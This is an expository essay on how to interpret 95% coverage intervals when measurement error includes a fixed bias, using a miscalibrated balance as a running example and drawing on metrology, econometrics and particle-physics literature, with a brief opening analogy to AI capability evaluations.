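# What coverage means when a systematic error is fixed rather than random

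## Why a constant bias makes "95%" ambiguous

Scientists commonly express measurement uncertainty as an interval around the measured value with a percentage attached, most often 95%. That percentage has a precise textbook meaning when all of the error is random, varying from one reading to the next. Its meaning becomes unclear when part of the error, called the systematic error or bias, stays the same however many times they repeat the measurement. This is an old problem in physics and chemistry laboratories, and it also arises in testing AI systems. An evaluator may want to claim 95% confidence that a model is below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. If the test fails to bring out everything the model can do, rerunning it will not correct the underestimate.

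### A balance that reads high

Consider a laboratory balance whose calibration weight is slightly lighter than its label. Every object on the pan then appears slightly too heavy. Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, uses a miscalibrated balance as a standard example of an error that shifts all readings together. In symbols,

x = θ + b + random error,

where x is the reported result, θ is the true value (the actual mass of the object) and b is the bias. The formal definition of b appears in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, which a joint committee of international measurement bodies maintains. There the systematic error is the average that infinitely many repeated measurements would give, minus the true value.

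Suppose that b is 4 milligrams and that single readings have a standard deviation of 5 milligrams. A technician reports the average of n readings. Each reading contains the same b, so the average does too, while the random errors differ in sign and partly cancel. The standard error s, the spread of the average from random error alone, is 5/√n, which is 1 milligram after 25 readings and 0.1 after 2,500. As n grows, the average converges to θ + 4.

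An interval that allows only for the random part therefore contains the true value less often as the number of readings grows. The usual interval, x ± 1.96s, should contain the true value 95% of the time. On this balance it does so about 87% of the time with a single reading, 64% with four readings and 2% with 25.

A constant bias can't be detected from the readings alone. A balance with a 4-milligram bias weighing a 100-gram object produces the same pattern of numbers as an unbiased balance weighing an object of 100.004 grams. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) explain in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* that a constant deviation shows up only when someone compares the results of different set-ups, and that correcting it takes information from outside the experiment.

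How a laboratory can deal with a bias depends on what it knows. Barlow's *Systematic Errors* gives the example of a steel rule calibrated at 15 °C and then used in a warmer room. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient, a correction removes the bias. If nobody thinks of thermal expansion, the result contains a mistake, which consistency checks may expose but no uncertainty statement can cover. The difficult case is when the experimenter knows that the rule has expanded but knows the room temperature only to within a few degrees. An allowance for bias in a 95% interval always concerns this last case. JCGM likewise notes that an unrecognised effect contributes to the error of a result but not to its stated uncertainty.

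### Coverage, confidence and credibility

The coverage of a procedure for making intervals is the fraction of its intervals that contain the true value, over a specified set of cases. Most of the confusion about "95%" comes from not specifying that set.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time over repeated samples. Any one interval that a laboratory computes either contains the true value or does not, and Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) stress in *Coverage Intervals* that the confidence level guarantees nothing about that particular interval.

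A 95% credible interval is a range that has 95% probability under a stated distribution of belief about θ. That distribution comes from taking a starting distribution, which expresses what is known about θ beforehand, and updating it with the data by Bayes' theorem. The percentage describes the particular interval, and it depends on the starting distribution. Both kinds of interval assume that θ has a definite but unknown value. Willink argues in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* that without such a value, no probability statement about the measurement would mean anything.

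With random error alone, the two kinds of interval often have identical endpoints, so in practice few people need to choose between them. Stoudt and colleagues analyze sixteen determinations of the iron content of an ore powder, with a mean of 67.10% and a standard deviation of 0.47. The ordinary confidence interval runs from 66.85% to 67.35%, and the GUM's recipe gives the same numbers. So does a Bayesian analysis that starts from almost no prior information, because it leads to the same t-distribution, as Kacker (2000) points out in *An Interpretation of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. When there is a bias, the two kinds of interval mean different things even if their endpoints still agree.

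### One interval with many success rates

Now suppose many laboratories each have a balance of the same type. Each balance has a constant bias, and the biases are normally distributed across the laboratories with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 milligrams. Every laboratory takes 25 readings, so s = 1. Everyone knows the spread of the biases, but not the bias of any particular balance.

The natural way to allow for the bias is to add the two variances, 1² + 2² = 5, and take the square root, which gives a combined standard uncertainty of about 2.24 milligrams. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% interval x ± 4.38 milligrams.

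How often does this interval contain the true value? It does so whenever the total error, b plus the random error, lies between −4.38 and +4.38. For a laboratory with a given bias b, the probability of that is the conditional coverage:

coverage at b = Φ((h − b)/s) − Φ((−h − b)/s), with h = 1.96 × √(s² + 2²).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and h is the half-width of the interval. The table gives the result for s = 1 and s = 0.1. The half-width shrinks only from 4.38 to 3.92 when s falls from 1 to 0.1. Negative biases give the same figures as positive ones.

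| Bias b (mg) | Laboratories with a bias at least this large, either sign | Coverage, s = 1 | Coverage, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 5% | 65% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all laboratories | | 95% | 95% |

The bottom row is 95% by construction. Over all laboratories, the total error is the sum of two independent normal quantities with variances 4 and 1, so it has a standard deviation of √5 and lies within 1.96 × √5 of zero 95% of the time. But hardly any individual laboratory has 95% coverage. About 83% of them, those with a bias smaller than roughly 2.74 milligrams, have higher coverage, usually much higher. The other 17% have lower coverage, in some cases far lower. A technician whose balance is off by 4 milligrams could repeat the whole experiment for years, and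 x ± 4.38 would still miss the true mass about one time in three.

As more data bring s toward zero, the half-width approaches 3.92, and each laboratory's coverage goes to 1 if its bias is smaller than that and to 0 if it is larger. In the limit, 95% of the laboratories are right every time and the other 5% are wrong every time. The 95% is then the proportion of laboratories whose balances have a small enough bias, not how often any single laboratory succeeds.

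Barlow makes the same point from a physicist's perspective. Repeating a measurement with a purely systematic uncertainty gives the same result every time, and a set of identical results is no basis for a probability. Sometimes a different set can provide one. A resistor marked 100 ± 10 ohms may have a resistance of 106 ohms in every experiment, but it came from a drawer of resistors whose values vary. Statisticians call such a set of real or imagined cases an ensemble. In the running example, the ensemble is the set of laboratories.

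Other biases are not drawn from any identifiable population. Barlow's example is a theoretical calculation that physicists have carried only to a certain order of approximation. Repeating the calculation gives the same inexact answer, so any figure for its inaccuracy has to express a judgement. A scientist who expresses that judgement as a standard deviation of 2 can still write x ± 4.38, using the same arithmetic as for the laboratories.

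### How the GUM came to treat both kinds of error alike

For much of the twentieth century, the standard advice was to keep systematic and random error separate. Guidance from the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) gave separate instructions for four cases, depending on whether systematic error, random imprecision, both or neither was negligible. De Courtenay and Grégis describe a reference gauge whose maker states only that its length lies within some distance of a nominal value. That limit is not a statistical variance, and if probability means long-run frequency, there is no legitimate way to add it to one. An honest report therefore gives both a probability statement about the random error and a bound on the systematic error.

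Two numbers are awkward to act on or use in another calculation, and national laboratories followed conflicting rules. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked its bureau, the BIPM, to resolve the problem. According to the GUM's foreword, the bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which. The bureau then convened experts from eleven national laboratories, who in 1980 wrote the one-page Recommendation INC-1.

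Collé and Karp (1987), in *Measurement Uncertainties*, reprint the recommendation and describe it as more an outline of an approach than a set of methods. Its main step was to stop sorting errors into random and systematic and instead sort uncertainty components by how they are evaluated. Category A holds components evaluated by statistical methods, and category B holds those evaluated by any other means. Each category B component gets a quantity that laboratories may treat like a variance, "the existence of which is assumed", although the text doesn't specify what population that variance describes. Laboratories then add these quantities to the category A variances in the usual way. The international committee approved the recommendation in 1981, and the GUM, first issued in 1993, developed it into a full procedure.

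In the GUM the categories became Type A evaluation, the statistical analysis of a series of observations, and Type B evaluation, which uses any other source, such as calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications, handbook values or general experience. In one of its examples, the certificate for a one-kilogram steel mass standard gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms at three standard deviations, so the user divides by three and enters a Type B standard uncertainty of 80 micrograms. If the user knows only limits of plus or minus a, and no value between them seems more likely than another, the user assumes a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is a/√3. In the running example, s = 1 would be a Type A figure. The 2 milligrams could be either type, depending on whether someone had surveyed the balances or judged their likely error from experience.

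There are strong reasons to stop dividing errors into random and systematic. Muller argued in 1978 that the same error changes category depending on how it is used. The random scatter in the calibration of a mass standard becomes a constant bias for everyone who later weighs things against it. Muller also observed that statistical estimates are not automatically more reliable than judgement. A standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and a seasoned judgement may do as well. JCGM repeats both points. They justify adding the variances, but they do not settle what the resulting percentage is a percentage of. Even if the 2-milligram standard deviation assigned to the bias is well estimated, the laboratory with the 4-milligram bias still has 65% coverage.

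The GUM's wording supports more than one reading of "95%". Clause 0.4 says an ideal method should provide an interval whose coverage probability or level of confidence "corresponds in a realistic way with that required", which seems to be about success rates. Clause 6.2.2 then restricts the term "confidence interval" to cases where, among other conditions, every component of uncertainty comes from a Type A evaluation. For all other cases the GUM uses "level of confidence", defined as the fraction of a probability distribution, described by the result and its combined uncertainty, that the interval contains.

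Stoudt and colleagues think a coverage interval is closer to a credible interval, or to a tolerance interval (one meant to contain a given share of a population), than to a confidence interval. Kacker finds that the GUM mixes frequentist and Bayesian statistics so ambiguously that many users take its intervals for ordinary confidence intervals, and proposes reading the whole document in terms of states of knowledge. GUM Supplement 1 (2008) moved some way in that direction. The current international vocabulary of metrology also leans that way. Its definition of a coverage interval, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) reproduces for accredited laboratories, ties the stated probability to "the information available", without reference to repetitions.

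A laboratory that reports x ± 4.38 milligrams "at 95%" may therefore be making any of three claims. The first is that if it repeated the weighing many times on the same balance, with the same bias, 95% of its intervals would contain the true mass. This is false for a balance that reads 4 milligrams high. The second is that 95% of the intervals contain the true value across a collection of laboratories, methods or measurement problems like this one. This is correct in the running example, but it leaves open whether this laboratory's interval is one of those that do. The third is that, given what the laboratory knows about its balance and the readings it has taken, it assigns a probability of 95% to the true mass lying in the reported interval.

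## Coverage over repeated measurements with the bias held fixed

On the strictest reading, "95%" means that 95% of the intervals from repeated weighings on the same balance contain the true mass. The interval x ± 4.38 milligrams does not satisfy this, which defenders of the strict reading see as a fault in the interval. They argue that a bias is a constant, so a 95% claim has to hold whatever value the bias has.

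### Why a constant should stay a constant

The strict reading is based on Barlow's point that identical results are no basis for a probability. On a balance with no random error, any interval would either contain the true value every time or miss it every time, so if the percentage refers to repetitions, only random error can produce the 5% of misses. Barlow falls back on judgement, whereas defenders of the strict reading keep the frequency meaning and set a stricter requirement for the interval.

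They can also appeal to consistency. Frequentist statistics defines probability as long-run frequency, so a fixed quantity has no probability distribution. Zech, in *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, writes that frequentist intervals are guaranteed to contain the true parameters at the stated rate, whatever values those parameters have in nature. Zech recommends against such intervals, but on other grounds.

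The bias is an unknown constant that affects the data but is not the quantity of interest. Statisticians call this a nuisance parameter. They do not judge a confidence interval for a mass by its average success rate over a population of masses. A procedure that worked for 95% of objects and always failed for the heaviest 5% would not be a 95% confidence procedure. By the same standard, a procedure that works for 95% of balances and always fails for the most biased 5% is not one either.

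The German metrologist Michael Grabe has made a related objection to official practice since the 1970s. In *Generalized Gaussian Error Calculus*, he writes that a constant error is at best the realization of a random variable, never the random variable itself. Similarly, a die that has landed under a cup shows one number even if nobody has looked. The GUM assigns a uniform distribution with mean zero to a bias known only within limits, so the calculation treats the readings as centred on the true value θ, when they are actually centred on θ + b. Grabe concludes that the standard uncertainty describes where the long-run average of the readings lies, while users want to know where the true value lies.

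Grabe traces this to Gauss, who restricted the theory of errors to random ones because he thought experimenters should eliminate constant errors themselves. They could not eliminate them all, and Grabe says metrologists probably chose to treat the remaining ones as random to save Gauss's formalism. In the 1950s C. Eisenhart had already described unknown systematic errors as biases, but his view never gained official acceptance.

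Grabe also argues that constant biases can be detected when scientists combine many measurements by least squares, the method that picks the values with the smallest sum of squared discrepancies. Suppose five laboratories weigh the same object, each with a standard error of 1 milligram. With random error alone, the squared deviations of the five results from their mean add up to 4 on average. If the laboratories also have constant biases of 3, −3, 2, −2 and 0 milligrams, the average rises to 30. In *On measurement uncertainties derived from "Metrological Statistics"*, Grabe uses the general version of this calculation to explain why adjustments of the fundamental physical constants kept producing discrepancies so much larger than expected that specialists debated abandoning least squares. Those discrepancies are good evidence that constant errors were larger than the analysts had allowed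 for. They don't show that treating constant errors as random is a mistake, because an analyst who had given each laboratory's bias a large enough variance would also have expected a large sum.

Grabe proposes treating the bias as a constant that lies somewhere between two stated limits, and adding the limit to an ordinary confidence interval for the random part. He attaches no probability to the result, because it mixes a statistical component with a non-statistical one, and expects it to locate the true value only with "reasonable certainty". This is more cautious than necessary, because the limit on the bias is enough to calculate a minimum success rate.

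### The guarantee a bound can give

Some limit on the size of the bias is essential, because a large enough bias brings the success rate of any interval of finite width arbitrarily close to zero. If the laboratory knows nothing about the size of the bias, only an infinitely wide interval meets the strict requirement.

Suppose the technician knows that the bias is at most 3 milligrams in either direction, and that s = 1. The conditional coverage of x ± h is Φ(h − b) − Φ(−h − b). Its derivative with respect to b is φ(h + b) − φ(h − b), where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. For positive b, h − b is closer to zero than h + b, so the density there is higher and the derivative is negative. Coverage therefore falls steadily as the bias grows. By symmetry, the same holds for negative biases, so coverage is lowest at b = 3 and b = −3. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric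 Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) proves this for any bias bound and any variance.

It remains to choose h so that coverage in the worst case is 95%:

Φ(h − 3) − Φ(−h − 3) = 0.95.

The second term is the chance that random error carries the reading more than h below the true value despite a bias of +3. That chance is less than one in a trillion, so the equation reduces to Φ(h − 3) = 0.95, which gives h − 3 = 1.645 and h = 4.645. The interval is x ± 4.65 milligrams, and it contains the true mass at least 95% of the time for every bias from −3 to 3.

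The usual 1.96 does not appear because it splits the 5% of misses equally between the two ends of the interval. When the bias is +3, practically all the misses happen at one end, so the whole 5% can fall there. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, give the same reason for not simply adding the largest bias to 1.96 standard errors: the bias cannot be large in both directions at once, so that interval would be longer than necessary. Their general rule sets the half-width at s times a multiplier. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean B/s and standard deviation 1, where B is the largest bias allowed. It is 1.96 when B is zero, 2.18 when B is half of s, 2.65 when B equals s, and 4.65 when B is three times s. They call such intervals honest, meaning that the stated coverage holds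 in every case the assumptions allow.

The drawback is that coverage is much higher than 95% in most of those cases. If the balance has no bias, x ± 4.65 misses about three times in a million. If the bias is 2 milligrams, it misses about four times in a thousand. Without knowing the bias, the technician knows only that coverage is at least 95%. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026), which develops a method for estimating the effects of policies from repeated observations on the same units, uses the longer formula, with 1.96. Its intervals are also conservative, with reported coverage of 1.00 in every design it simulates.

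Armstrong and Kolesár (2018) show in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* that a method with 95% coverage for every bias within the bound can't give much shorter intervals when the bias happens to be small. Even when the bias is exactly zero, the most favourable case, the best possible method's intervals are on average at least 71.7% as long as theirs in all the problems they study. In the balance example, the same formula gives 97%. The readings carry information only about the sum θ + b, so they cannot be used to tell whether the bias is small.

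Taking more readings reduces only the random error. In the table, the bound on the bias stays at 3 milligrams and the standard deviation of a single reading stays at 5 milligrams, while the half-width is recalculated for each number of readings.

| Readings | s (mg) | Half-width (mg) | Coverage if b = 2 | Coverage if b = 3 | Coverage if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4.65 | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |
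| 100 | 0.5 | 3.82 | 99.99% | 95% | 36% |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 250,000 | 0.01 | 3.02 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The half-width approaches 3 but never goes below it. Physicists who study quarks are in roughly this position. Charles, Descotes-Genon and colleagues (2016) recount in *Modelling theoretical uncertainties in phenomenological analyses for particle physics* that two decades of faster computers and better algorithms shrank the random error in the simulations the field depends on. Most of the remaining error comes from approximations in the theory, and larger samples do not reduce that part. In such a case the coverage percentage is not very informative. With 250,000 readings, x ± 3.02 has essentially 100% coverage for nearly every bias within the bound, and almost all of its width comes from the assumption that the bias is at most 3.

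The last column shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. With a true bias of 4, the success rate drops from 74% to 36% and then to zero as the readings accumulate, because the interval narrows to a range that excludes the true mass. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026), which uses the same kind of interval, notes that its guarantee covers every discrepancy within the stated limits but none beyond them.

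### Covering the true value or the whole range

Economists reached the same kind of interval from a different problem. They call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. A survey with missing answers is the standard example. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 people to learn what share of a population owns a car. They get answers from 800, of whom half say yes, and they know that 80% of the population would answer. If none of the people who didn't answer own a car, the share is 40%. If all of them do, it is 60%. The answers don't rule out any share in between. An estimate of 50%, the midpoint, has an unknown bias of up to 10 percentage points, and contacting more people at the same response rate would not reduce this bias.

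Sampling error makes both ends of the range uncertain, and researchers have to decide whether their interval should cover the whole range or only the true value. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noted that earlier methods aimed to cover the entire range with 95% probability, and proposed covering the true value instead. Covering the range is more demanding, because an interval that contains the whole range always contains the true value, but an interval can contain the true value without containing the whole range. In the survey, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from 37.7% to 62.3% for the true share and from 37.2% to 62.8% for the whole range.

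For the balance, the range of masses that would remain possible after infinitely many readings extends 3 milligrams on either side of θ + b. The interval x ± h contains all of this range only if the random error is smaller than h − 3 in magnitude. For this to happen 95% of the time, h must be 3 + 1.96 = 4.96, where 1.96 is the two-sided multiplier. The interval x ± 4.65 contains the full range only 90% of the time, although it contains the true mass at least 95% of the time. The interval x ± 4.96 contains the true mass at least 97.5% of the time. Grabe's way of combining the systematic and random components also gives about 4.96 when s is known, so its users could state a minimum success rate of 97.5% for containing the true mass.

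Imbens and Manski's argument for the shorter interval is the one that produced 1.645 earlier. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to at most one of its ends, so only one end is at risk. They noticed a trap here. If the researcher always uses 1.645, coverage drops toward 90% as the range shrinks to a point, and the interval for a survey with a few missing answers could be shorter than for one with none. They fix this by choosing a multiplier C that satisfies

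Φ(C + W/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where W is the width of the range. C is 1.96 when W is zero and falls to 1.645 when W is large compared with s. With W = 6 and s = 1, and C written as h − 3, this is the same equation as the one for the balance. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that their most general result relies on a hidden assumption about how precisely the data reveal the width. That matters when researchers have to estimate W. It doesn't affect the balance, where the technician states the bound in advance.

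Imbens and Manski say that the choice between the two kinds of interval depends on the application. A 95% statement about the mass of an object concerns one true value, so the half-width of 4.65 is enough. The half-width of 4.96 is for a claim about every value the experiment could not rule out.

### Where the bound comes from

Everything so far depends on the technician knowing that the bias is at most 3 milligrams. One could object that this bound is also a belief, so the strict reading has only replaced a subjective probability distribution with a subjective number.

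In some problems the limits come from arithmetic or physics rather than belief. In the survey, the share among the people who didn't answer must lie between 0 and 100%. *Constraints versus Priors*, a paper on the two schools of statistics, gives a physical example in which the energy a specimen absorbs from an X-ray beam must lie between zero and the beam's total energy.

A bound can also come from a separate experiment. Suppose the laboratory checks its balance against reference masses and finds, with 99% confidence, that the bias is no larger than 3 milligrams. The technician can then aim for 96% coverage under the bound instead of 95%, which widens the interval slightly to x ± 4.75. The bound is wrong at most 1% of the time, and when it is right the interval misses the true mass at most 4% of the time, so the total failure rate is at most 5%. The bias is still held fixed over repetitions,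 but each repetition now includes the check as well as the weighing. Barlow (2025), in *Systematics*, a lecture for particle physicists, accordingly classes systematic errors measured in a supporting experiment as frequentist.

The same lecture calls it Bayesian when an experimentalist affirms that a calibration will not have shifted by more than 2% during a run. The objection is right in this case, because a number that rests on someone's assurance expresses that person's belief, even if it is stated as a limit. Charles and colleagues treat theoretical errors as fixed biases within a chosen range, and they describe the choice of range as "important, but arbitrary".

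Measurements can show that an assumed bound on the bias is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two balances give results 8 milligrams apart, with little random error in either, at least one must have a bias of about 4 milligrams or more, so a bound of 3 milligrams is wrong. If the balances agree, both could still be off by the same amount. Armstrong and Kolesár reach a similar result for economic models, where the data can give a lower limit on the size of the bias but not an upper one. They recommend reporting that lower limit to check whether the assumed bound is too small.

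Their work on regression also shows that other methods still depend on a bound on the bias. There the bias arises because an analyst fits a straight line to a curve, and the bound limits how sharply the curve can bend. A popular alternative uses only data very close to the point of interest and sets no explicit limit, but Armstrong and Kolesár show that at any given sample size it implicitly assumes one, which they can calculate. The choice of limit can change a study's conclusion. They reanalyzed a study that had found that helping counties apply for funds from Head Start, a US programme for young children from poor families, had a large and statistically significant effect on child mortality. Once they allowed for bias, the uncertainty was much larger than the study had reported unless they assumed that the underlying curves were almost straight.

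The main reply to the objection is that a bound assumes less than a distribution. A uniform distribution between −3 and 3 has the same limits but also implies that the bias has a one-in-three chance of being smaller than 1 milligram in magnitude. That extra information shortens the interval. If the bias varied uniformly between the limits from case to case, x ± 3.67 would contain the true value 95% of the time on average, but only 75% of the time when the bias is 3. *Constraints versus Priors* argues that distributions intended to be uninformative can add a great deal of information to a bound.

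A bound on the bias is also easier to test than a distribution for it. If a comparison with a better instrument shows that a balance's bias is 4 milligrams, the claim that it is at most 3 milligrams is false. The same finding doesn't refute the claim that the bias came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. A balance has only one bias, and a single value can't refute the shape of a distribution. Here, the distribution would produce biases at least that large about 5% of the time.

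A bound is a weaker assumption than a distribution confined to the same limits, but it can be a stronger assumption than a distribution that extends beyond them. A hard limit of 3 milligrams rules out a bias of 3.1 milligrams, while that normal distribution allows it. In the collection of laboratories with normally distributed biases, 13% have a bias above 3 milligrams, and a technician in one of those laboratories who asserted the limit would be wrong.

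A limit on the bias that is safe enough for a 95% claim may be much too tight for a claim with an error rate of one in a million, because the chance that the limit is wrong is then the main source of error. To address this, Charles and colleagues propose an "adaptive p-value", which sets the range allowed for the bias according to the significance being claimed. This removes a mismatch between the two kinds of error, but there is no longer a single limit on how large the bias can be.

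When the bound is a judgement, the strict reading lets us say that if the bias is at most 3 milligrams, the procedure succeeds at least 95% of the time. The percentage is a frequency, and only the condition rests on judgement. Armstrong and Kolesár suggest making the condition visible by plotting the interval against the bound, or by reporting the smallest bias at which a finding breaks down. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026) similarly calculates the largest bias under which an effect combined from several studies remains statistically significant.

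Suppose a technician wants to claim that an object weighs less than 100.010 grams, and the balance gives an average reading of 100.003 grams with a standard error of 1 milligram. The average is 7 milligrams below the limit. Subtracting 1.645 milligrams for random error at the 95% level leaves about 5.4 milligrams, so the claim holds as long as the balance reads low by no more than that. The technician can report this figure without asserting any bound on the bias, and a reader who knows that type of balance can judge whether an error that large is possible.

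## Coverage over many laboratories, methods or measurement problems

A laboratory has one balance, but customers, regulators and other scientists use results from many laboratories, whose biases differ. Some frequentists therefore count how often intervals contain the true value across all these laboratories. They still define probability as a frequency, but the repetition is over laboratories instead of over weighings on one balance. For them x ± 4.38 milligrams is a sound 95% interval, and the misses from a laboratory whose balance reads 4 milligrams high are among the 5% allowed for.

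One motive is that worst-case intervals are longer than many users need. If biases vary evenly between −3 and 3 milligrams, x ± 4.65 contains the true mass 99.3% of the time on average, instead of 95%. Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, consider this excess a drawback, and quote a 1950 remark by the statistician Stevens that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated proportion of times". Their example is a manufacturer who sells biscuits in 200-gram packets and must keep the share of underfilled packets below a legal limit. Because the factory balance has errors, the manufacturer rejects any packet whose reading is below 200 grams plus a safety margin. Overstating the uncertainty of the balance makes the manufacturer overfill every packet, and understating it risks prosecution.

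### The bias as one draw from a population

The New Zealand statistician Robin Willink gives the fullest version of this reading. He treats each systematic error as if it came from a probability distribution, which he calls its parent distribution. Willink and White quote similar advice from an engineering textbook by Coleman and Steele, who recommend assuming that a systematic error is "a single realization drawn from some statistical parent distribution". The 4-milligram bias is then one draw, made when the laboratory acquired its balance. A laboratory corrects for any bias it knows about, so the parent distribution has mean zero, and its standard deviation describes how large the remaining errors tend to be.

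Write p(b) for the conditional coverage at bias b, and g(b) for the density of the parent distribution. The success rate over the whole population is

average coverage = ∫ p(b) g(b) db.

When an interval's coverage p(b), averaged over the distribution g of biases, is 95%, Willink calls it an average confidence interval. The interval moves with the reading, so p(b) does not depend on the object's mass, and the 95% average holds whatever masses customers bring in. The mass itself therefore needs no distribution, and Willink rejects giving it one.

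The population can consist of different measurement problems instead of balances. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the confidence interval in 1937, allowed a long run in which one interval is for a mass, the next for a voltage and the next for the speed of light. According to Willink and White, the frequentist promise is that 95% of all the 95% confidence intervals that scientists calculate in independent measurement problems will contain the true value. Willink calls the fraction of correct intervals in such a mixed series the practical success rate.

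When all error is random, each 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The fraction of intervals that contain the true value therefore approaches 95% over a long series, whichever problems come up. With biases, the chance differs from problem to problem, and the fraction approaches the average of those chances. That average is 95% only if the biases vary as much as the laboratories have assumed.

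Overestimates and underestimates of the spread do not cancel. Suppose every laboratory assumes a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, but the true figure is 1 milligram for half of them and 4 for the other half. The first half's intervals contain the true value 99.8% of the time and the second half's 71%, so overall coverage is about 85%. Overestimating the spread can raise coverage by at most 5 percentage points, from 95% to 100%, but underestimating it can lower coverage by far more.

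Willink acknowledges that much of this falls outside classical statistics and calls his approach "extended classical statistics". Treating a systematic error as a single draw from a distribution is an established frequentist practice, though some frequentists object, as Grabe does, that the draw has already happened. A defender can answer that a random error is also fixed once the technician has taken the reading, and that a confidence level has always described the procedure rather than the individual result. This answer only partly succeeds, because the technician can take another reading at will but needs another balance to see another bias.

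### What the 1980 working group meant

Willink also claims that official practice started from this reading. Recommendation INC-1 did not say what population its assumed category B variances describe. Willink (2024), in *Paradox?*, finds the answer in the working group's longer accompanying report. There the group argued that the only workable solution was to follow the general law of error propagation, in which the essential quantities are the variances of the measurements. It added that experimenters have to assume something about "the underlying population", and let them choose whether that population is Gaussian or rectangular (uniform between two limits).

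Repeated measurements of an object can form a population, but the object's mass is a single number. Willink concludes that the assumed variance belongs to an imagined population of errors made in measuring a constant, and that metrologists who later assigned a distribution to the constant itself misread the recommendation.

Willink and White trace the confusion partly to the word "event" in the GUM, where clause 3.3.5 bases a Type B uncertainty on the degree of belief that an event will occur. If the event is that the measurement error falls between two limits, the clause is about a population of errors, and Type B evaluation has the same logic as Type A. If the event is that the mass itself lies between two known numbers, the clause is about belief in a statement about a constant.

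The 1980 wording is good evidence of what the working group intended, but weaker evidence about the GUM. Willink and White infer that the GUM's writers must have shared the group's intentions because they based the guide on INC-1. But a committee working a decade later could have adopted the recommendation and understood it differently. Willink and White themselves cite clause 4.3.5, which gives an input quantity a 50% probability of lying between known limits, as a sign that the GUM attaches distributions to constants.

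The group left the shape of the bias distribution to the experimenter, which does little harm in the balance example. If the biases have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, the interval x ± 4.38 milligrams contains the true value 95% of the time when their distribution is Gaussian and 97% of the time when it is uniform. The group also left the spread of the biases to the experimenter, and that matters much more.

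### What counts as repeating a measurement

Whether a bias varies depends on which measurements count as repetitions of the same process. In *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (1963), Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, compares measurement to a production process whose products are numbers. He holds that an operation cannot be regarded as measuring anything unless its output varies only in a stable way. To check for stability, a laboratory must first decide which changes of procedure, apparatus, surroundings and observer still count as the same process. Eisenhart requires these allowable variations to cover the circumstances likely to occur in practice, and the experiments that determine the standard deviation must sample those circumstances at random.

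In the balance example, this decision changes both the bias and the standard deviation. If the process is "take 25 readings on this balance", its long-run average is θ + 4 and its standard deviation is 1 milligram. If the process is "take 25 readings on any balance of this type", its long-run average is θ and its standard deviation is √5, or 2.24 milligrams. The 4-milligram error is a bias in the first process but part of the scatter in the second. Similarly, in routine chemical work, an error in the morning's calibration affects every result that day but changes from day to day, so results vary more over several months than within a day.

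In Michelson's 1879 measurement of the speed of light, which Eisenhart discusses, varying conditions exposed an error. Michelson corrected for thermal expansion, yet his results still depended on temperature. Humidity changes the refractive index of air, and at Annapolis, where he worked, humidity is closely related to temperature in June and July. If he had taken all his readings at one temperature and humidity, this error would have been the same in each of them and the data would not have revealed it.

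Eisenhart's broad idea of repetition supports Willink's approach, but Eisenhart set a stricter condition for using percentages. He says that a laboratory that cannot sample the relevant circumstances at random must extrapolate from its data and set partly subjective bounds on the systematic error. A confidence level then does not apply. He would allow "confidence limits" for a final result only in the rare cases where the possible systematic error is negligible compared with the random error. By this standard, a manufacturer who tested a random sample of balances could justify a success rate over balances of that type, but a technician who only imagined the population could not. Willink accepts imagined populations because otherwise most laboratories would have no percentage to report, but the accuracy of that percentage depends on how well the imagined spread matches the real one.

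### Identical and similar experiments

Particle physicists had to make the same choice explicitly. A detector records only a fraction of the events it is designed to detect, and physicists need that fraction, the efficiency, to turn a count into a rate. An error in their estimate of the efficiency distorts every rate they calculate from that detector's counts in the same proportion.

The usual definition of coverage refers to infinitely many identical experiments. In *Coverage of Confidence Intervals for Poisson Statistics in Presence of Systematic Uncertainties*, Conrad, Botner and colleagues propose replacing "identical" with "similar", so that quantities such as the efficiency vary randomly between experiments. They tested both definitions on Cousins and Highland's 1992 method, which averages over a probability distribution for the efficiency before calculating the interval. When the true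 efficiency varied between simulated experiments as the method assumes, allowing for the uncertainty added no excess coverage. When the efficiency was the same in every experiment, coverage was higher than necessary.

That excess arose because Conrad and colleagues set the true efficiency in the fixed case equal to the value the physicists had assumed, so the systematic error was zero. The interval x ± 4.38 almost never misses on an unbiased balance for the same reason. An efficiency fixed far enough from the assumed value would have lowered the coverage.

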